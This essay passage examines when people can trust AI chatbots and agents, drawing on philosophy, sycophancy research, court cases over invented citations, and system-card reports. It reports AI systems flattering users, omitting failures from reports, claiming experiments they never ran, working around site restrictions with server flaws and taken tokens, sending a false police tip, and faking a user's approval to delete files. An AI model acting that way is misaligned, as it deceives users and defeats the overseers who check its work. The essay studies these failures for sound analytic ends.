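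Fragility matters in practice because it makes a track record harder to use. If a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a model that has answered well when the charity worded the questions may not do so when the tenant words them.

Pritchard doesn't consider a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. Whether abstaining could make the remaining answers safe depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Two chatbots could each get 99% of answers right on the same hundred questions about deadlines, but the first might always get the same question wrong and the rest right, while the second gets each question right on 99 attempts out of 100. Both would be perfectly calibrated if they always stated 99% confidence.

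Every answer from the second chatbot is like a lottery draw, but this is easy to fix by voting. If the attempts are independent, a majority vote among three of them will be wrong at most about 3 times in 10,000. The first chatbot would give the same 99 right answers every time, so they already look safe. Voting wouldn't remove its one error, but it could avoid that error by declining to answer. If it declined because it lacked the information, and would decline other questions for the same reason, its remaining answers would be a lot like the newspaper's results, which go to print only after someone has confirmed them.

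Current models haven't reached that point on hard questions. Among Gemini 4 Carbon's answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 7% were wrong, even though it often declines to answer. The theory also doesn't settle how broad a group of questions to consider when judging whether a model is safe. A chatbot might be safe on deadlines in a large state but unsafe on deadlines in general, and the tenant's question belongs to both groups. This suggests that "generative AI" is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe. Pritchard allows that developers could make AI trustworthy, at least in the way an object can be, by fixing what makes it unsafe. He also accepts that people can gain knowledge with its help if they check what it tells them, as the tenant would by reading the statute.

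### Trustworthy at doing what?

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp think that AI can already be trustworthy, and that philosophers have missed this because they modelled trustworthiness on people. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023), they point out that one self-driving car can be more trustworthy than another, although neither has a will or a character.

They don't think Hawley's commitments solve the problem. A machine doesn't literally commit itself to anything, but one could say that its design commits it to working in a certain way. A cancer-detecting AI whose design made it miss the simplest tumours would then be perfectly trustworthy, as long as it worked as designed. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by taking on few commitments, but a self-driving car that wouldn't drive anywhere wouldn't be trustworthy.

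Simion and Kelp argue that something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. Its design function is what its designers intended it to do. It may also have an etiological function, the useful effect that explains why things of its kind continue to exist. Hearts exist today because they pumped blood in our ancestors, so a heart that doesn't pump blood isn't doing what it should. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Cancer-detecting AI exists because it finds tumours, so a system that misses simple ones is untrustworthy even if it follows its design exactly.

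The account also explains why different systems need different qualities. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring AI should be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know what to change. A diagnostic AI may not need to be explainable to patients, who might understand little of the explanation.

Critics objected that this would make it possible for an AI to betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that this may not be absurd. John's colleagues expect sandwiches only in the sense that they predict them, but people can also expect something in the sense that it ought to happen. In that second sense, we can expect a machine with a function to perform it. If betrayal only requires failing to do what one should have done, then a machine can betray us, but so can a broken toaster. The tenant's complaint against a lawyer friend who didn't bother to look up the date is partly that the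 friend should have cared, and having a function doesn't mean that a machine should care.

Kelp and Simion also say we need an account of trustworthiness that can apply to AI, because AI now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors, and patients may refuse to rely on systems they don't trust. That is a good reason to want patients to rely on those systems, but it isn't evidence about what trust is.

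A more damaging objection is that an AI's function may be bad for its user. Nyrup (2023), in a commentary also called *Trustworthy AI*, describes systems that reliably do what they are for but are untrustworthy because their purpose conflicts with the user's interests. YouTube's recommender system, for example, exists to keep people watching, and might do that by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. This answer is consistent, but it means nobody can judge a chatbot's trustworthiness without deciding what chatbots are for. They probably continue to exist both because they inform people and because people enjoy using them. Giving someone a wrong deadline violates an obligation if the function is to inform, while a flattering answer fulfils one if the function is to be enjoyable.

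### Learning from a machine nobody fully understands

Philosophers say that people who learn something by being told it know it by testimony. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) says that standard theories allow only people to testify. They assume that a testifier intends to inform, can be held responsible for the truth of the claim, and is the kind of thing that can be trusted. Yet a driver comes to believe that a road is closed when a navigation system announces it. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers have no less reason to believe them after finding out that a machine is speaking.

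Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a claim or allow the listener to infer one. An AI must have generated it without anyone other than the listener being directly involved. Receiving it must also feel similar to being told by a person. A chatbot's answer qualifies, but a defibrillator's recorded instruction doesn't, and neither does a text message from someone's brother that a phone reads out. The people and institutions behind the chatbot are then responsible for the answer's truth, although it may be hard to say which of them.

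This describes what happens when a tenant asks a chatbot a question, but not when the tenant should believe the answer. Under Freiman's full definition, a person gains knowledge if an output meets the three conditions and is true. If a chatbot made up a date of birth that happened to be right, the user would count as knowing it. Few philosophers would accept that, so the definition needs a further condition, such as Pritchard's safety or a good track record. The definition also requires the output to feel like a person's, which is the resemblance that Pritchard thinks misleads people.

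A track record may be the only reason anyone can offer for trusting a model, since even its developers can't fully explain how it reaches its answers. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that this doesn't rule out trust, because the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI don't require an explanation, though other kinds may. In an interview for ABC radio's Philosopher's Zone, *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he imagines finding an alien device in a field and discovering that it is very good at suggesting recipes. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but it seems fine to rely on it once we've used it for long enough. Likewise, a hospital can measure how often a diagnostic AI is right, and for which patients, without knowing how it works.

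Ning Fan disagreed with Baron, arguing that opacity makes such systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replied that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

Baron's example works partly because cooks find out at every meal whether the device was right. The tenant may not find out until the claim fails. The alien device also does one familiar task, whereas people ask a chatbot new kinds of questions every day, and its past record is weaker evidence of how well it will answer those. Understanding how a system works helps most with these new questions, because it can show where a good record stops applying. An engineer who knows that a bridge depends on a certain kind of bolt can predict how cold weather will affect it before anyone has driven over it in winter. This doesn't make explanation necessary for reliance, and Baron agrees that explanation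 can make relying on a system easier.

People may also need explanations for reasons unrelated to reliance. Baron gives the example of an Australian who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, the welfare agency. If officials can only say that an AI worked it out, the person is in no position to challenge the debt, even if the system is very accurate. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues on similar grounds against uses of AI that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check outputs. Buijsman says the important thing is being able to explain the decision, which opaque systems can support if they have the right role. The tenant who asks for a deadline is in a different position, because nobody has decided anything about them yet and the law is public.

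### Goodwill and flattery

If goodwill separates trust from reliance, it makes sense to ask whether models behave as if they had it. A friend who wishes a tenant well will tell them that a deadline has passed, even if they would hate to hear it. Researchers test models for the opposite tendency, sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned an answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Pritchard claims that models are indifferent to the truth, and he takes as a sign of this that they withdraw false statements as soon as a user objects. The early model's withdrawal of true statements supports his claim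 more strongly, since its retractions evidently depended on the objection and hardly at all on the facts.

Later models still flatter people about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. Yet participants rated these replies as better. The flattery also increased their trust in the model and their willingness to use it again, although a well-meaning friend would avoid flattering them.

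Training a model to sound kind can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, 2025). The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. The problem didn't show up in their scores on standard benchmarks, which were about the same as before.

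If people reward agreement and comfort, training will produce more of both, even if nobody intends the errors that follow. A friend may also bend the truth to be kind, but usually still cares whether the tenant gets the deposit back, and will speak up when enough is at stake. We have no comparable reason to expect this of a warm chatbot. A tenant who writes "I'm so worried, please tell me I still have time" may make the chatbot more likely to get the date wrong.

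### When developers train for the signs of trustworthiness

People judge each other's honesty partly by cues that are hard to control. Most people get nervous when they lie and struggle to act normally, and humans have had a long time to become sensitive to this. A model doesn't get nervous when it lies, and its developers train it on the judgments of people, who approve of replies that seem candid, modest and considerate. A trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one would both learn to write that way, because both would earn the same reward for it. A reader can then learn hardly anything from a considerate reply about which of the two wrote it.

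Training for a sign doesn't always destroy its value. Calibration training rewards stated confidence and has made it far more informative, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right, and a model can't score well just by sounding modest. A human rater who can't check an answer can judge only its manner. Training for a sign therefore destroys its value when a model can produce the sign more easily than the quality it is supposed to indicate.

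A developer can reward a model for accurate short answers by checking them against known correct answers, but no such check exists for goodwill. Researchers can look for goodwill in a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a neighbour, and this evidence is harder to fake than a tone of voice. However, if developers started to reward models for internal activity that looked honest, that activity could also lose its value as evidence.

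Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), which the company uses in training, aims for a model that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. Claude might conclude, even correctly, that it should resist human oversight in some case. But people don't have the same evidence Claude has, so the constitution asks it not to undermine appropriate oversight anyway.

The constitution's standard requires more than good values. Kelp and Simion describe a perfectly trustworthy person whose reputation a joker has ruined with false evidence. The person is still trustworthy, but nobody who has seen the evidence should trust them. A model that acted on excellent values in ways nobody could verify would be in a similar position, and would fail the standard. The standard is also closer to Hawley's view of trust than to Baier's, because people would count on the model to stay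 within known limits, whatever its feelings toward those people.

A written standard isn't evidence that Claude meets it. Because Claude is trained on the constitution, it would probably describe itself as supporting oversight whether the training had given it that disposition or only taught it to talk that way. Better evidence would come from how Claude behaves when breaking a rule would help it finish a task and it has no reason to suspect a test. The tenant can't collect that evidence alone and depends on whoever tests the model and publishes the results.

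## When is it justified to rely on a deployed model?

The tenant relies on the court's website without knowing who typed in the deadline. That person may be careless, but lawyers would soon complain about a wrong date, and the court would have to correct it. One proposal is to build similar arrangements around AI models, so that people have good grounds to rely on them without first settling what a model believes or whether it means well.

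### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is trust in someone's intentions, from social trust, which is the ability to count on strangers and depends on their behaviour being reliable and predictable. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town because you know the friend, but delivering parcels for a whole country takes a post office, which people can use without knowing anyone who works there.

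Social trust in this sense is close to what philosophers call reliance, and laws and technology give people the reason to rely. Schneier expects people to confuse the two kinds of trust when they use AI, because a chatbot talks like a friend but is a service that a company runs for profit. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether that is because the hotel suits them or because the hotel paid the company. He calls such services double agents, and wants governments to regulate the companies behind them rather than the AI itself.

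In a shorter essay with the same title, Schneier argues that the company controlling a personal assistant should owe its users a fiduciary duty. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already have this legal duty to act in a client's best interests, because they need unusual access to people's affairs. Under such a duty, a company couldn't take money from landlords to discourage tenants from claiming their deposits.

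A duty of loyalty protects the tenant less against honest mistakes. A company that wants the best for the tenant can still run a model that has learned the wrong deadline, so the tenant would also need a way to recover the loss. Suppose a wrong deadline costs each tenant 500 dollars, and only one in five traces the loss to the chatbot and claims compensation. If the company had to repay only those tenants, each error would cost it 100 dollars on average. To bear the full cost of its errors, it would have to pay 2,500 dollars per claim, which is the loss divided by the share of tenants who claim. Schneier accepts that regulation depends on detecting violations as well as on large penalties.

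He also wants politically accountable public models, built by governments, universities or non-profit groups. These would remove the profit motive, but a government may have its own reasons to influence what a model tells voters.

### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) sets out what evidence would have to show to justify relying on an assistant. The assistant must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developer must also be competent and aligned. The table gives an example of each condition failing, based on cases in the paper.

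| | Competence fails | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It manages the money of a user who can't tell when its advice is bad | It gives convincing but unsafe medical advice learned from an amateur forum |
| Developer | It builds an assistant for essential needs without learning what users need | It makes the assistant favour airlines and hotels that have paid |

Manzini and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, want evidence from three levels to justify relying on an assistant. In design, developers should test the assistant and study how people use it, including whether its manner leads them to expect too much. In company practice, companies should publish their commitments, have a team independent of the builders test the model, and monitor it after release. In outside governance, regulators, auditors and professional bodies should check the company's evidence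 and give users a way to seek redress.

Design tests, a company's own checks and outside oversight each cover for weaknesses in the others. Developers can't foresee every use of an assistant, so design tests aren't enough. A company's own checks may give way to commercial pressure, and it may have good reasons to keep some results secret. Outside bodies face what the paper calls the problem of many hands. When one company builds the model and another turns it into a product, it is unclear who should answer for a failure, because the first controls the model but can't anticipate every use, and the second may have no access to the model's workings.

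Manzini and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough. For a single answer, the rule for when to skip a check gives a threshold, which was 99% in our tenant's case. A threshold is much harder to set for an assistant that does many kinds of work.

### Why good answers aren't enough

Even a long run of correct answers may not show that a company will keep serving its users. In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber separates three things a user might assess. At the object level, the user asks whether the answers are consistently true and free of important omissions. At the process level, the user asks where an answer came from and whether the system presents competing views fairly. An openly partisan system can still be trusted at this level, as a lawyer arguing for a client can. At the system level, the user asks how the AI will behave under pressure from its owners, governments or attackers.

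Goldhaber imagines an adviser that helps someone plan a trip to Paris and is right every time, then suddenly recommends rebooking to Des Moines, where its owner is based. A subtler adviser might be honest 99% of the time and biased only at important moments. Testing can miss such bias. If a model gave a biased answer to one in a thousand random questions, a test of 300 questions would find no bias 74% of the time (0.999 to the power of 300). Testing also can't detect bias that the owner introduces afterwards, however many questions are used.

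Goldhaber therefore wants developers to write safety cases and public institutions to verify them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. For the tenant, the object level is the date and the process level is the quotation from the statute. The system level includes whether the chatbot's owner also sells software to landlords, which the tenant would probably never think to ask.

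### Invented cases and an airline's promise

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer did his research with ChatGPT and filed a brief citing six court decisions that didn't exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The invented decisions had names, dates and reference numbers, which normally suggest that somebody has read the decision, so the format conveyed confidence even before ChatGPT said the case was real.

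People who could check a model's output don't always do so. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer 10,000 dollars because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were made up. It refused to award the other side its costs, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. Anyone with a legal database could have found the problem in minutes, and checking all 23 quotations at three minutes each would have cost 345 dollars at 300 dollars an hour.

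In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of the case found the cited decisions persuasive, so he looked them up and discovered that some didn't exist. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. In the three cases above, the lawyers or their firms paid the penalties and the chatbot's developer paid nothing. That seems fair when a lawyer has signed the brief and could easily have checked it. It is less clear what to do about people without a lawyer, who also file invented citations but may not know how to look up a case.

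In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give these reductions after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

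Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada hadn't explained what kind of software the chatbot was, and the result didn't depend on it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it offers a practical answer to the problem of many hands, which is to hold the company offering the chatbot responsible. Its reasoning would help the tenant if the court or the landlord ran the chatbot, but not much against the maker of a general-purpose one, which has promised nothing about deposits.

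### Doctors given faulty advice

A doctor should be better able than an airline passenger to notice bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors do notice it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half the doctors only sound advice and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

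Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 62% on the cases with faulty advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors would do better without it.

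The doctors saw the case notes and a fluent recommendation, and knew enough to compare them. A patient usually sees only the doctor's conclusion and may not know that a model contributed to it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient suffers first, though the doctor or hospital may later have to pay. A hospital therefore takes a risk if its only safeguard is the doctor's review. The review removes some errors, but faulty advice can also influence the doctor.

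### Where and when to vote

Suppose that, just before an election, one in ten of a chatbot's answers about where, when and how to vote is wrong or outdated. Voters don't have a doctor's knowledge, and they usually have no one to review the answers.

Even if someone had measured that rate, it might not apply to a particular voter. The testers might have used the interface for software developers, without some of the public website's safeguards. The voter therefore couldn't tell from the model's name alone whether the result applied.

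An outdated registration deadline looks like a current one, so the voter may see no reason to doubt it. Election offices publish the rules, so checking is easy. If it takes two minutes, or about 67 cents at the rate we used for the tenant, then a one-in-ten error rate makes the check worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than about 7 dollars to avoid losing their vote. The voter bears the loss, which nobody can reverse after election day. A company could reduce the risk by sending voters to the official page, though this would add a click for them and the company would lose some of their attention.

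### When software acts first

In all these cases somebody could read the answer before acting on it. Agents take many actions before anyone reads anything, and small error rates add up. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that gives

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

so nearly two thirds of 100-step jobs would contain at least one error. To complete 90% of such jobs without an error, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

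Real steps are seldom independent. If an agent got 99% of steps right but made all its errors in the same 1% of jobs, 99% of jobs would succeed. If it instead made exactly one error in every 100-step job, none would succeed. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If errors were independent, an agent that repaired nine out of ten would raise its success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to about 90%. An agent's reliability on long jobs therefore has to be measured on long jobs, because it can't be inferred from tests of single steps.

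Most users can't review a hundred steps, so they read the agent's summary. They then rely on the agent both to do the work and to report what went wrong.

### How honestly do agents report their own work?

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company reported similar tests of their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. The results vary greatly because the tests measure different things.

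| What the test measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicted the work, in training | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| The same | Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |
| Used a leaked solution to a coding task without telling the user | Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |
| Saw leaked information and didn't report it, despite instructions to | Mythos 5 | about 25% |
| Pretended to have used a tool it didn't have | Mythos 5 | 13% |

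The 0.18% is a share of all training episodes on a common set of tasks, including those where nothing went wrong. The program that flagged the false reports was also built to catch only clear-cut cases. If the model failed at one task in ten and its false reports were all about failures, it would have misreported 1.8% of its failures.

In June, Anthropic (2026) asked models to summarize records of coding jobs, all of which showed clear signs of failure, such as tests that didn't pass. Most earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Even so, this test is a better guide than the 0.18% to whether a model will summarize a failed job honestly.

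In the test with leaked solutions, the researchers left the answer in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Using that answer could be sensible, but a user who believes the model worked out the fix itself will overestimate what it can do next time. The sample was too small to show a difference from several earlier models.

In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". The model couldn't run code in that chat, so it couldn't have run the game. A method that translates a model's internal activity into words produced a description of the passage as an invented account of an experiment. A reader who didn't know that the model couldn't run code would have had no reason to suspect this.

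In the June tests on leaked information, models nearly always disclosed having seen it when asked afterwards. But when the instructions called using the information "cheating", the models' final reports were less likely to mention it. A user who wants a candid report may do better to ask the agent neutrally what it looked at than to warn it beforehand against cheating.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review that compared the June document with earlier Anthropic system cards and with ones from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and didn't test the models. Their review is useful, but it provides much less assurance than an auditor repeating the experiments would.

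### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company attributed most of them to persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. For example, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its calculations there. In another test, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a local government's property map and accessed data that normally requires a fee.

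In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip saying the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

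The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police had flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it kept most of the affected organisations anonymous, in some cases at their request.

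Nobody at the police department had chosen to rely on Claude. Advice about when to trust a chatbot doesn't help people in this position. They depend on the precautions of whoever runs the agent and on their own spam filter. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. This is the kind of outside rule that Manzini and colleagues had in mind, although it takes effect only after a company notices the incident.

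Training may explain some of the persistence. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks gave it a login page but no password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test with a similar obstacle, every Claude model tried to obtain a login in every run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training. Roughly half of its training tasks of this type had encouraged or allowed such tricks.

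### Safer designs and what they cost

One way to prevent wrong answers is for a model to abstain when it is unsure. If each withheld answer has a chance p of being right, then for every error avoided, users lose

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

right answers. At 80% that is four right answers per error, and at 98% it is 49. The tenant's stakes are high enough to rule out acting on a 98% answer unchecked, but the tenant would still rather have the date, clearly marked as unconfirmed, because it speeds up the search on the court's website. Abstention suits cases where people can't check or probably won't.

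Developers differ in how they balance answering against declining, even from one model to the next. Anthropic reported in June that Opus 4.8 had improved on factual tests mainly by declining when uncertain, whereas Mythos 5 improved by getting more questions right. When a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, Mythos 5 made up a response 18% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

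A chatbot could also show confidence based on how often it has been right about similar questions. In the experiments on displayed confidence, people benefited when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. An auditor can also check a figure such as "297 of 300 deadlines correct in this version". But someone has to establish the right answers. For 300 questions, that would cost 1,500 dollars at the tenant's rate and far more at a lawyer's. Separate figures for fifty states would need 15,000 questions and cost 75,000 dollars at the tenant's rate. A single national figure would cost less, but might not reveal a state where the model is usually wrong.

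Users can scale their checks to the stakes. Suppose approving a step takes a minute. If an agent asked for approval at each of 100 steps, the user would spend an hour and forty minutes on approvals and would probably stop reading the requests. If it asked only before the three steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting or submitting a form, approval would take three minutes. The user would then have to accept mistakes in the other 97 steps, and the job might wait all night for an answer.

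These checks have to be in the surrounding software, because written instructions can fail. Search Engine Journal reports that Haiku 4.5 was told in one test to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 got past a check requiring the user's explicit approval for a deletion by making up a quotation from the user. A button that only the user could press would have prevented this. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the activity Anthropic monitored, but a service handling a million requests a day could still have up to a hundred of them each day.

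Automatic blocks also have drawbacks. Anthropic expects its security filters for Fable 5.1 to keep stopping some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. After discovering the incidents on real websites, it also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves on it. Companies can save human effort by having one model review another's work, though Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude had written them.

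Finally, people need to know when the system has changed, since an update can make an old track record misleading. Manzini and colleagues point out that an update can also add abilities, such as making payments, that users of the older version don't expect. Anthropic's apps, for example, already tell the user which model answered when a safety filter passes a request from Fable 5 to an older model.

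People soon start dismissing frequent notices without reading them, and letting customers stay on an old version means paying to run it and leaving its known faults in place for longer. A developer that had to announce and retest every change might also take longer to correct a wrong deadline. It could make urgent corrections immediately and reserve prominent notices for changes that affect how people should use the answers. For the tenant, one line beside the date would be enough: "This version has not yet been tested on legal deadlines."
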